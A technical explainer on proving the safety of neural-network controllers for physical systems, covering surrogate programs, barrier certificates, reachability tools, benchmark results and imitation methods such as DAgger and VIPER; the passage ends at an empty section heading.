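# Verifying learned controllers through simpler surrogate programs

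## What has to be proved, and where a surrogate program comes in

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to control physical systems such as drones, cars and cooling plants. Such a network, called a *learned controller*, takes the measured state of the system, such as its position and speed, and returns a control action, such as a motor force. Engineers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. A high reward does not guarantee safety, because the trials cover finitely many situations and a physical system can enter infinitely many. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no permitted starting point leads to an accident.

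Such a proof is hard to obtain for a network with tens of thousands of weights. One alternative is to construct a *surrogate program*, a short explicit rule that behaves much like the network, and prove that the program is safe. The program may be a single linear formula, a polynomial, a few if-then branches or a decision tree. The proof then applies only to the program and must still be connected to the network.

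### The closed loop

The inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright on its pivot, is a standard small example. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses a version whose state consists of two numbers, the rod's angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. The controller returns one number, the action, which pushes the rod one way or the other. The rod is the *plant*, the physical system under control, and a differential equation describes how its state changes under a given action. Together, the plant and controller form the *closed loop*, in which the controller receives the state and outputs an action, the action changes the state, and the controller receives the new state.

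A digital controller does this at fixed instants and holds its action constant in between. Zhu and colleagues therefore work with a step-by-step version of the plant equation. Write s for the state, f(s, a) for its rate of change under action a, and t for the time step (0.01 seconds in their experiments). With a controller π in place, the next state s′ is

s′ = s + f(s, π(s)) × t.

A proof about this equation applies to the real rod only as far as the equation describes the rod accurately. Zhu and colleagues replace the non-polynomial terms of the pendulum's equation with approximations, and they note that the stepping formula can also be inaccurate when the dynamics are highly nonlinear.

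The starting set contains every state whose angle and angular velocity are both between −20° and 20°. The unsafe set contains every state where either is outside −90° to 90°; a rod past 90° has fallen over.

The pendulum network in their experiments has two hidden layers, one of 240 neurons and one of 200. If the layers are fully connected, that makes about 49,000 adjustable numbers. The program that Zhu and colleagues synthesised from a pendulum controller for the task above has two:

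action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

The reported layer sizes are for a stricter task, in which the rod may not swing beyond 23° and the program needs three if-then branches. Either program is still far smaller than the network. The one-line formula is also easy to understand. If the rod leans to the right and is moving to the right, both terms are negative and the action pushes it left. More importantly for a proof, substituting the formula into the approximated plant equation leaves polynomials in two variables, which existing solvers can handle.

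A program with two numbers may be able to stand in for a network with 49,000 because the program only has to keep the system safe, not perform well. Zhu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They cite experiments in which a robot under a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently, as a well-trained network could. The program for the stricter pendulum task needed three branches, so a single linear rule is not always enough.

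### Kinds of safety property

"Safe" needs a definition before anyone can prove it, and the definitions differ mainly in how much time they cover.

*Safety over unlimited time* means that the closed loop, started from any state in the starting set, never enters the unsafe set. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their programs. *Safety over a fixed time* requires the same thing only up to some number of steps H. A pendulum that drifts slowly outwards might be safe for 100 steps but have fallen by step 400. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) specify that a cart must keep a pole balanced forever, but they check only the first ten steps because unlimited time is difficult. A fixed time may be enough for a manoeuvre with a natural end, such as parking.

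A *reach-avoid* property requires the closed loop to enter a goal region without touching the unsafe set on the way. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, points out that this combines safety (nothing bad happens) with liveness (something good eventually happens). A car that never moves may be safe, but it fails a reach-avoid property. Whether a run can still count as unsafe after it reaches the goal is a matter of convention. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, count any run as safe once it has entered the goal, which is reasonable only if the task ends there.

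A check over a fixed time can sometimes prove a property for unlimited time. Bastani and colleagues used a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a bouncing ball in play. To prove that the controller never loses, they needed to show only that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. Their first attempt failed because the verifier found a starting state from which the ball got past the paddle. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the plant but not the controller.

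### What a proof delivers

A *barrier certificate* is a function that assigns each state a number that is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if the closed loop can reach it. The system starts on the non-positive side and cannot cross over, so one function proves safety for unlimited time without computing where the system goes. The states on the non-positive side also form an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains every starting state and that the closed loop never leaves. This set marks out where the program is provably safe. For the one-line pendulum program, it is much smaller than the ±90° that the task allows. The states between its edge and the 90° limit are not themselves unsafe, but some presumably lead to a fall. An ordinary barrier certificate does not prove that the system ever reaches a particular state. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal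 Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe this as the general trade-off with certificates, which scale well but typically cover only staying within a region or settling towards a target.

A *reachable-set computation* instead begins with the whole starting set and computes, for each later step, a set that contains every state the closed loop can occupy. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact sets are generally intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains the true one and is usually larger. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, the closed loop is safe up to the last step computed. If one of them lies wholly inside the goal region, the system is provably in that region at that step. Kresse and colleagues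 also enclose the states that the system passes through between control steps, which a check at the control instants alone would miss. Each step starts from the oversized set of the step before, so the excess tends to grow, and the method usually cannot prove safety for unlimited time. It can if the set at some step lies inside the set of the step before, because later steps then add no new states.

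A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof for a system that is unsafe (as modelled), and *incomplete* if it fails to find a proof for some safe systems. Over-approximation explains both properties. The enlarged set includes every state the system can enter, so it misses no unsafe ones. But it may also include unsafe states that the system can never enter, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

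A failed verification is therefore ambiguous. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It first searches for a concrete violation, then tries a quick bound, then splits the problem into smaller pieces until it succeeds or time runs out. "Falsified" refers only to the condition under test. A state that violates the conditions on a candidate barrier certificate rules out that candidate, but the controller may still be safe. Zhu and colleagues face the same ambiguity when their solver finds no certificate among the polynomials it may use. Their "counterexample" is a starting state that the proof does not yet cover. Better engineering can reduce this ambiguity but cannot remove it. Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, so no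 algorithm can settle every case.

### The gap between program and network

Even if the proof for the pendulum program is complete, the verifier is sound and the plant equation is accurate, the proof does not yet establish anything about the network. Zhu and colleagues write that a safety proof of the program "does not automatically lift" to the network it stands in for.

The proof shows that from any state s in the invariant, the program P moves the system to a next state, s + f(s, P(s)) × t, that is also in the invariant. It shows this only for the action P(s). The network outputs π(s), which moves the system to s + f(s, π(s)) × t, and this may be a different state. If the two actions are close, this state may still be in the invariant. If it is outside, the proof no longer applies. Once their states differ, the two closed loops choose actions from different states, so a small disagreement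 can lead to larger ones.

Fitting the program more closely to the network helps but does not guarantee that the network is safe. The search that produces the program compares the two actions only at sampled states, and it also penalises the program heavily for entering unsafe ones, so it does not optimise for resemblance alone. If the network lets the rod fall from some starting state, any program that is safe from that state must act differently from the network somewhere along the way. A valid proof about the program is therefore compatible with a dangerous network. In the stricter pendulum task, for example, Zhu and colleagues proved the three-branch program safe for the 23° limit, but the network from which they derived it, running alone, produced 60 unsafe cases in 1,000 simulated runs.

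There are four ways of dealing with this gap, and they lead to different conclusions.

One way is to prove an *error bound*, which means showing that the network's action never differs from the program's by more than some amount ε anywhere in the region of interest. It is then enough to prove that the program stays safe under any disturbance of up to ε to each of its actions, because the network behaves like one such disturbed program. Abate describes the same pattern for simplified models in general. The analyst tightens the property to allow for the error, or builds the error into the simple model as uncertainty, and refines the model if the result is too weak. Of the four ways, only this one ends in a proof about the network running unaided. It requires proving something about the network at every state in the region, which is the kind of work the surrogate was meant to avoid, but bounding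 the network's output once is less work than following it through thousands of steps.

An easier approach is to estimate agreement from samples. The analyst draws many states and measures how often the program and the network choose the same action, a share known as *fidelity*. This estimate does not prove agreement, and it can mislead because where the disagreements fall can matter far more than how many there are. Bastani and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a policy that departs from the original in only a tiny share of states earns no reward, while one that departs often earns nearly the maximum.

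The program can also serve as a *shield*. The network stays in control, and at every step a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead; otherwise the monitor substitutes the program's action, which provably keeps the system inside. The guarantee applies to the network, program and monitor together, and it depends on the monitor predicting correctly.

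Finally, one can deploy the program instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues do this with decision trees, using the network only to train the trees. The gap between the two then no longer matters, because the network doesn't control anything. But the program may perform worse than the network, and performance was the reason for training a network.

### Origins

The proof technique is older than the networks people now apply it to. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* used barrier certificates, previously a tool for testing mathematical models against data, to prove safety. Unlike virtually all existing methods for hybrid systems, theirs did not have to compute reachable sets, either exactly or approximately.

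In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program whose outputs stayed close to the network's. They limited the search with a *sketch*, a template that restricts the shape of the program and leaves its numbers open. One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. The programs could complete a lap but did not drive as well as the networks. Readability was a large part of the aim, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still covers this work as a route to policies that people can interpret as well as verify. Also in 2018, Bastani and colleagues put verification first and extracted decision trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes.

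Zhu and colleagues joined the two lines of work in 2019 by making the safety proof part of the search for the program. They used a surrogate because they had found the leading network verifiers then available ineffective for a neural controller with complex dynamics running for unlimited time. Li and colleagues now describe checking barrier conditions on neural controllers directly, with a verifier that processes tens of thousands of pieces of the state space in parallel on a graphics processor. Whether a surrogate is needed has therefore become an open question for each controller.

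## Deciding whether the network can be verified directly

A proof about the network itself does not require showing how closely a surrogate matches it, so it makes sense to try for one first. Success depends on the size of the network, the number of control steps, the form of the plant's equations and the length of time the property covers.

### On-off patterns

Many neural controllers consist of *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron forms a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but there can be a very large number of patterns. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the upper limit as 2 to the power of the number of neurons. That limit is 1,024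 for 10 neurons, about a million for 20, and more than 10^132 for a ReLU network with 440 neurons, the size of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum controller.

Most of these patterns never occur. With two state variables, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and 240 lines cut a plane into at most 28,921 pieces, far fewer than 2^240. But deciding whether some input in a given region makes a ReLU network break given limits on its output is *NP-complete*. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Katz and colleagues (2017). Running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether it breaks the limits, but every known algorithm for finding such an input, or proving that none exists, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

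That is the worst case, and practical verifiers often do much better by approximating first and splitting later. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3 over the region of interest. The neuron may be on or off, but its output always lies between 0 and the straight line 3(z + 1)/4. The line is at most 0.75 too high, at z = 0. Treating "on" and "off" as separate cases removes this error. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how leading verifiers put such lines around every undecided neuron, combine them into bounds on the network's output, and split a neuron into two cases only where the bounds are too loose. Neurons that stay on or off throughout the region never need splitting. Graphics processors work on many cases in parallel, and the method scales to large networks as long as the verifier examines only the network.

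### Errors that grow from step to step

In a closed loop, the excess in each over-approximation carries over into the next step and can grow even when the plant does not spread the states out, a phenomenon called the *wrapping effect*.

Suppose a system rotates every state by 45° about the origin at each step, starting from an upright square of states with sides of length 2, centred on the origin. The true set of states never changes size. But a verifier that can store only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a larger upright box, then rotate all of that box at the next step, so its boxes keep growing.

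| Step | True set | Side of the computed box | Computed area ÷ true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | upright square, side 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | tilted square, side 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 2 | upright square, side 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | tilted square, side 2 | 5.66 | 8 |
| 8 | upright square, side 2 | 32 | 256 |

After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the computed box has 256 times the area of the true set. Smaller steps make this worse. Over a quarter turn, two steps of 45° double the side of the box, while 90 steps of 1° multiply it by 4.7. A controller that acts more often can therefore be harder to verify, even if it steers more smoothly.

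A verifier can remove the error in this example by storing *zonotopes* instead of boxes. A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map and a shift. A tilted square is a zonotope, so the verifier can follow the rotation exactly. Nonlinear plants bend straight edges, so many tools also use *Taylor models*, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. These shapes fit much more closely than boxes, but some excess remains at each step of a nonlinear system.

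### The link between state and action

A second source of excess is the way the network and the plant interact. In a toy loop where the next state is s + a and the controller outputs a = −0.5s, each step halves the state. If the starting set runs from −1 to 1, the true set after one step runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

Now suppose the verifier computes only the range of the controller's output, −0.5 to 0.5, and passes that range to the plant. It must then allow for the action +0.5 in state 1, although the controller never produces that action in that state. The computed set of next states therefore runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After five steps, the true state is within 0.03 of zero, but the computed set extends to 7.6 on either side. The verifier would report that it cannot confirm that the loop is safe, even though the loop settles quickly.

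Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, explain that existing tools for networks and for differential equations usually represent sets differently, so connecting them requires a conversion at each control step that discards information about how the variables depend on each other. To reduce this loss, they use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. When passing the state to the network, their algorithm converts the linear part of the Taylor model exactly and encloses only the nonlinear remainder in a box. When returning the network's output to the plant, it keeps the state's Taylor model from the previous cycle and replaces only the control inputs, which preserves the recorded dependencies among the state variables. With this method, JuliaReach became the first tool to analyse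 every benchmark in the 2021 edition of the ARCH-COMP competition.

Other tools avoid the conversion. Some represent the network with the same sets as the plant, or enclose it in a polynomial. Akinwande and colleagues go further and represent the plant and network over all time steps as one large graph of operations. Their verifier then bounds a late state in terms of the starting state, which preserves the link between state and action across steps. In the toy loop, it would substitute −0.5s for a and obtain 0.5s with no error. They did this work because they think existing tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear plants of real autonomous systems, and they report significant improvements over those tools.

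### Unlimited time and non-polynomial functions

Even perfectly tight reachable sets cover only a fixed number of steps, so proving properties over unlimited time usually requires a barrier certificate. If the closed loop is polynomial, *sum-of-squares programming* can search for one. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. Neural networks do not fit this method directly because their usual activation functions are not polynomials. Sigmoid and tanh, which many networks use instead of ReLU, level off for large inputs, while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit. ReLU is zero for all negative inputs, but a polynomial that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, note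 that the method generally needs the plant, the control inputs and the certificate to be polynomial.

ReLU can be expressed indirectly through polynomial conditions, because the output y = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. But this adds a variable for every neuron. To write a general polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares, the solver fills in a square matrix with one row for each term of degree two or less. With the pendulum's two state variables, the matrix has 6 rows. With 440 neurons added, it has 98,346, unless the solver can exploit special structure. Replacing the network with a one-line program keeps the problem at two variables, which is much of the appeal of a surrogate.

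However, proving safety over unlimited time does not always require a new certificate. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, describes an approach called VerSAILLE that begins with a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in which states. An engineer first uses a theorem prover to prove that any controller obeying the rule keeps the plant safe forever. A verifier can then check that the network's action obeys the rule in every state, without simulating the loop. VerSAILLE has been demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. It requires an envelope that someone can prove safe, and for many plants no such envelope is available.

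### What reachability tools can prove

The best evidence of how much these difficulties matter in practice comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" whose organisers run all the verification tools on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues published results for the same benchmarks and all of these tools except NNV.

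The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The plants have from two state variables (a pendulum) to 12 (an airplane and a quadrotor). The following 2026 results show the range of difficulty. A time means the tool proved the property, and "5 × 20" means five hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
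|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
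| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | no result |

The fourth tool, immrax, took between 0.04 and 33 seconds for the four properties it verified, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously, so its results are not directly comparable.

Network size explains little of this pattern. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, and three tools verified it in about 10 seconds or less. CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, has only four state variables but a control step every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps over 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the over-approximation grow, as the rotating square would lead one to expect. For docking, they attribute the difficulty to the property itself, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares,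 so the property is nonlinear in the state variables. CORA's developers add that their computed set "explodes over time" although simulated runs look stable.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, so comparing them helps show how training affects verification. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second learned from whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into only 25 pieces for the second, compared with 640 for the first. Retraining the network may therefore be an alternative to using a surrogate for the proof, if the engineer is free to retrain it and the new network still performs well.

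The choice of tool also matters. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. In 2025 NNV needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds for the two-variable pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in under a second. So an "unknown" result from one tool is weak evidence that a network can't be verified directly.

A successful result may also cover fewer starting states than it seems to. In the unicycle benchmark, the vehicle travels about 10 units towards its goal, but the starting set is only 0.05 units wide in each direction. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's result for CartPole covers 40% of the original range in each of four variables, or less than 3% of the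 volume.

Direct tools can also show that a controller is unsafe. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the property, CORA repeats it with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation could be wrong. In 2026, three tools found violations for the airplane and for one of the two double-pendulum controllers, taking at most 7 seconds each. A safety proof for a surrogate program would not have revealed these violations.

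These results have barely changed in recent years. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that the returning tools verified only one more instance in 2025 than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 outcomes as "essentially unchanged." The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the harder double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Fixed benchmarks are an imperfect measure of progress, since most of the 12 were already solved. But docking and the full CartPole problem were unsolved in both years, and neither involves a large plant.

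### Certificates for the network itself

A barrier certificate avoids several of these difficulties. The verifier checks an inequality over a single step, so error does not build up across steps.

Li and colleagues combine the plant, the neural controller and the certificate, which can itself be a neural network, into a single function of the state. Their verifier splits the region into boxes until a linear lower bound on this function is positive in every box. The action appears inside the function as π(x) rather than as a separate range, which preserves the link between state and action. The function does not have to be polynomial.

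Vertovec and colleagues tested a related method in November 2025. They use a network B as the barrier, with B zero or positive on the safe side (the opposite sign convention from the one introduced earlier). In their experiments the condition amounts to

rate of change of B + B ≥ 0

wherever B is zero or positive. At the boundary, where B = 0, it means that B cannot fall, so the system cannot cross. Further inside, B may fall, but only at a rate limited by its own value. The rate of change is the gradient of B multiplied by the plant's equation. The method encloses each of these between linear functions over a small region, a triangle if there are two state variables, and combines them into a linear lower bound on the whole expression. It splits a region along its longest edge wherever the result is inconclusive.

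The same networks were also tested with dReal, an *SMT solver* (a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied). On two benchmarks where the barrier had two layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two others dReal ran out of time, while the new method finished in 25 seconds on one and 145 seconds on the other, whose barrier had 512 neurons. The hardest case took 36 minutes on a single consumer graphics card and required more than three million regions.

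These figures are impressive, but in the benchmarks with a control input, the condition requires only that *some* allowed action satisfies the inequality in each state. This proves that the plant can be kept safe, but not that a particular trained controller does so. The remaining benchmarks have no control input. Verifying a particular network requires inserting its action into the condition, as Li and colleagues do, which adds a second network to the function that the verifier must bound.

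The linear bounds also leave some cases undecided. Ren and colleagues offer an exact test for barriers made of ReLU neurons. Such a barrier is linear on each of its pieces, so the boundary of the safe set consists of flat facets. The set is invariant exactly when the system's motion never points outwards through any facet. The test follows the boundary from piece to piece and skips the pieces it doesn't cross. If the proposed set fails, it is not invariant, which rules out that barrier but not the controller.

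Verification still requires finding a certificate, and training one may fail. Li and colleagues describe ways of training the controller and the certificate together, which helps only if the controller can still be changed. Verification also becomes harder as the number of state variables increases. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes for a pendulum with two variables, but 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12. Splitting only where the bounds are loose reduces the number of boxes but does not remove the exponential growth.

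### When a surrogate is worth the extra gap

The easiest first step is to search for a violation by simulation and use a validated run to confirm any violation found. If the network is unsafe, it needs retraining or a shield.

If the search finds nothing, the next step depends on the property. If the property covers a fixed time, direct reachability is the better option when the network has at most a few hundred neurons, the task lasts about 50 control steps or fewer, and the starting set is small or can be split with little computation. The 2026 results suggest a time budget of a few seconds to an hour. These figures describe benchmarks that tools have solved and are not firm limits, so it is worth trying more than one tool and, where possible, a more robustly trained network before giving up. If the property must hold for unlimited time, direct verification suffices when a proved control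 envelope already exists, or when the plant has few state variables and someone can train a certificate that passes the check with the network's own action included.

A surrogate is attractive when a verifier can handle the network alone but struggles with the closed loop. In CartPole, for example, verifying the network directly means carrying the verifier's errors through 500 rounds of plant and network. With a surrogate, the verifier can analyse the loop with the simple program in place of the network, then bound the difference between the two once, over a fixed region. Verifiers already handle this kind of task for large networks. The case for a surrogate is stronger if the plant is polynomial and the property covers unlimited time, because a polynomial program allows the use of sum-of-squares methods. A surrogate also makes sense if the program will run anyway, as a shield or as the controller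 itself.

If every program simple enough to verify differs from the network by more than the program's safety proof can tolerate, an engineer who needs a guarantee for the network running on its own has to return to verifying the network directly.

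## Choosing the form of the program and fitting it to the network

A program's form affects both how closely it can follow the network and how hard it is to prove safe. An engineer fixes the form by writing a sketch, which is a template with blanks for the numbers, and then searches for numbers that make the program act like the network. A richer form usually fits better but is harder to verify, so it makes sense to start with the simplest form and try a richer one only when it fails.

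### What each form costs the verifier

| Form | Example | Size | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | pendulum | 2 numbers | almost none |
| Polynomial | any cubic in two state variables | 10 numbers | higher degree in every inequality |
| If-then branches over linear rules | Duffing oscillator | 2 rules | one proof per rule, jumps in the action |
| Decision tree | cart-pole; Atari Pong | 2 leaves; 385 leaves | sets of states cut at every leaf boundary |
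| Free-form Python | steel rolling | dozens of lines | translation of the code into logic |

A linear rule multiplies each state variable by a number and adds the results. The sketch that Zhu and colleagues use also allows a constant, so a rule for n state variables and one action has at most n + 1 numbers. One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, a kind of nonlinear spring with position x and velocity y:

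rate of change of x = y

rate of change of y = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

Substituting the linear rule a = 0.39x − 1.41y turns the second line into −2.01y − 0.61x − x³. The result is still a cubic in two variables, so the controller has not made the proof harder.

A polynomial program adds terms such as x² and xy. With 16 state variables, a linear rule has 17 coefficients and a cubic has 969. The degree is a bigger problem, because checking a barrier certificate involves evaluating it at the next state, which multiplies the certificate's degree by that of the closed loop. For a linear plant with 16 state variables and a certificate of degree four, a linear program gives a polynomial of degree four, and the matrix in the sum-of-squares problem has 153 rows. A cubic program raises the degree to 12 and the number of rows to 74,613. For the Duffing oscillator, a cubic program would not raise the degree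 of the closed loop, because the plant already contains x³. Polynomial programs therefore suit plants that are small or already of high degree. Zhu and colleagues' language permits them, but all 15 of their benchmarks used linear sketches, including one with 18 state variables.

If no single linear rule works, a program can use different rules in different regions of the state space. For the Duffing oscillator, Zhu and colleagues' tool returns 0.39x − 1.41y inside one region and 0.88x − 2.34y in the rest of a second region. Each rule is proved for only some of the starting states, but together the proofs cover all of them. The tool adds these branches in a loop driven by failed proofs, which the next section describes. Eleven of the 15 benchmarks needed one rule, and the rest needed between two and four. The number of state variables does not reliably predict how many rules are needed. A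 platoon of eight cars with 16 variables needed one rule, while cart-pole, with four variables, needed four.

Branches make the program's action jump at the edges of regions. Near x = 2, y = 0, the Duffing program's action changes from 0.78 to 1.76 across the edge of the first region. A verifier that tracks sets of states must split any set that crosses this edge and track each piece under its own rule. With two rules, there can be up to 1,024 sequences of rules over ten steps. Zhu and colleagues avoid this growth by proving each rule safe within its own region. A state in the first region then stays there, so the Duffing program can switch rules at most once in a run.

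A decision tree has many more branches but simpler ones. Each internal node compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf returns an action, usually a constant. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect reward. Constant leaves make each step easy to verify. *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting and verifying tree controllers, splits a box of states along the leaf boundaries. Every state in a piece receives the same known action, so the verifier does not have to bound the controller's output. Kresse and colleagues point out that any controller defined over a finite partition of its inputs has this advantage. However, the number of pieces can grow quickly. If every set straddles three leaves, ten steps can turn one set into 59,049.

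Trees with constant leaves are a poor match for smooth controllers. The one-line pendulum rule switches between pushing left and pushing right along a diagonal line, where the angular velocity is about −2.05 times the angle. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase. In the student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) gave the tree an extra input combining angle and angular velocity, so that one test could cut diagonally. Their tree, at most seven tests deep, kept a pole balanced for 1,000 steps in all 50 trial runs. But the pole rocked between two angles instead of settling, and the controller reversed its push at high frequency, which would wear out real machinery. One might still prove that this controller keeps the pole from falling, but not that it brings the pole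 to rest.

Linear formulas at the leaves can solve this problem. Bastani and colleagues used a tree with one test and two linear leaves to prove that cart-pole settles at its balance point. Only one leaf is active close to that point, so they could verify the controller as a single linear rule, which took the solver 3.9 seconds. The guarantee they report covers only states within 0.03 of the balance point in each variable.

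A program with memory is also harder to verify, because a proof about the closed loop has to treat past readings as additional state variables. The racing-car program that Verma and colleagues synthesised, for example, uses the last five sensor readings. It consists of two *PID controllers*, a standard industrial type that adds up weighted terms for the current error, the accumulated recent error and the rate at which the error is changing. The two controllers differ only in their target engine speed, and the program switches between them depending on whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line.

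### Imitation and its blind spot

The simplest way to set the program's numerical parameters is to run the network in simulation, record each state with the action the network chose there, and fit the program to these pairs. This is called *behavioural cloning*. But the data come only from runs that the network controlled, so when the program is in control and chooses a different action, the system may enter a state that the data do not cover. If the program differed from the network at 1% of steps, independently each time, about 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such difference.

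When Verma and colleagues fitted a racing program only to laps driven by the network, the search found nothing within 12 hours that could finish the race on either of two tracks. Those laps gave the program no guidance once it strayed even slightly from the network's path.

The standard remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It works as follows:

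1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first program.
2. Run the program and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit the program again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The data thus shift towards the states that the program produces, including those its mistakes lead to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as robust to this drift. The method needs an expert that can supply actions for thousands of states, which is easy when the expert is a network. But a network returns an action for any state, and that action may be a bad one when the state is unlike any it met in training.

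Al-Tamari and Kadour used a substitute that needs only one round of data collection. While collecting data, they added random noise to the network's actions to push the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. However, the data covers the states that the noise produces, which may not be the ones that the program's own errors produce.

### Weighting the states that matter

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement between the program and the network alike. In pole balancing, though, one push in the wrong direction hardly matters when the pole is nearly upright but ends the run when the pole is about to fall. Bastani and colleagues' method, *VIPER*, accounts for this difference when it fits a decision tree.

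It relies on the *Q-function*, which many reinforcement learning methods produce along with the network. Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and the network takes over afterwards. V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a state is

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

which is the loss from the worst possible action there. Suppose V is 100 in two states. If the worst action in one still leads to a reward of 98, its weight is 2. If the worst action in the other leads to 5, its weight is 95. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, then draws a training sample in which each recorded state appears in proportion to its weight, and fits a tree to the sample with a standard algorithm. After many rounds it keeps the best tree.

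The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score one point lower, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. Smaller trees are also faster to verify. Bastani and colleagues computed how far a given state can move before the tree's action changes, which took under 3 seconds for VIPER's perfect-scoring tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's.

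VIPER's weights measure lost reward, so if the reward barely penalises a collision, the states just before one get little extra weight. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for a version of the method with a convex loss, but tree learning does not meet that condition, so VIPER itself is a heuristic. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

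A good imitation can also have faults that the network did not. The network did not lose the ball from the starting state where Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree did. Near the edge of the screen, the tree made the paddle oscillate and miss. Besides lengthening the paddle, they found that they could repair the tree by adding one test at the top that selects a safer action in the faulty region. The verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A comparable repair to a network would normally require retraining it.

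### Random search with a penalty for unsafe states

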